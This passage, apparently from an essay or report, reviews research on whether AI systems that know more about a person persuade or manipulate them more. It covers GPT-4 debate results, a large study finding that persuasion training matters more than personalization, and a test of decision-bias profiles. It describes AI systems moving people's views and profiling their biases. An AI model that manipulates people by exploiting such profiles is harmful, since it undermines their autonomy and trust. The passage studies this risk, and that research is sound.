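People may also be easier to manipulate when a system has an accurate model of them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

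A much larger set of experiments found that personalization hardly mattered. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training models to persuade had a far larger effect, and it works on people the system knows nothing about. For political arguments, then, people get little protection from being hard to read, and a system that reads them better probably adds little risk. Neither study tested a system that had built up a detailed picture of someone over months and was being used to sell them something.

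The kind of information a system records about a person may matter more than the amount. Ye and colleagues' profile of how a person makes decisions included predictions about which reasoning biases she was prone to, which a manipulator would want to know. When the model already had her background and values, adding that profile didn't significantly improve its predictions on any measure. The test was small and used two models from one family. If the result holds more widely, developers could keep the record of a person's values and delete the record of her biases with little loss of accuracy.
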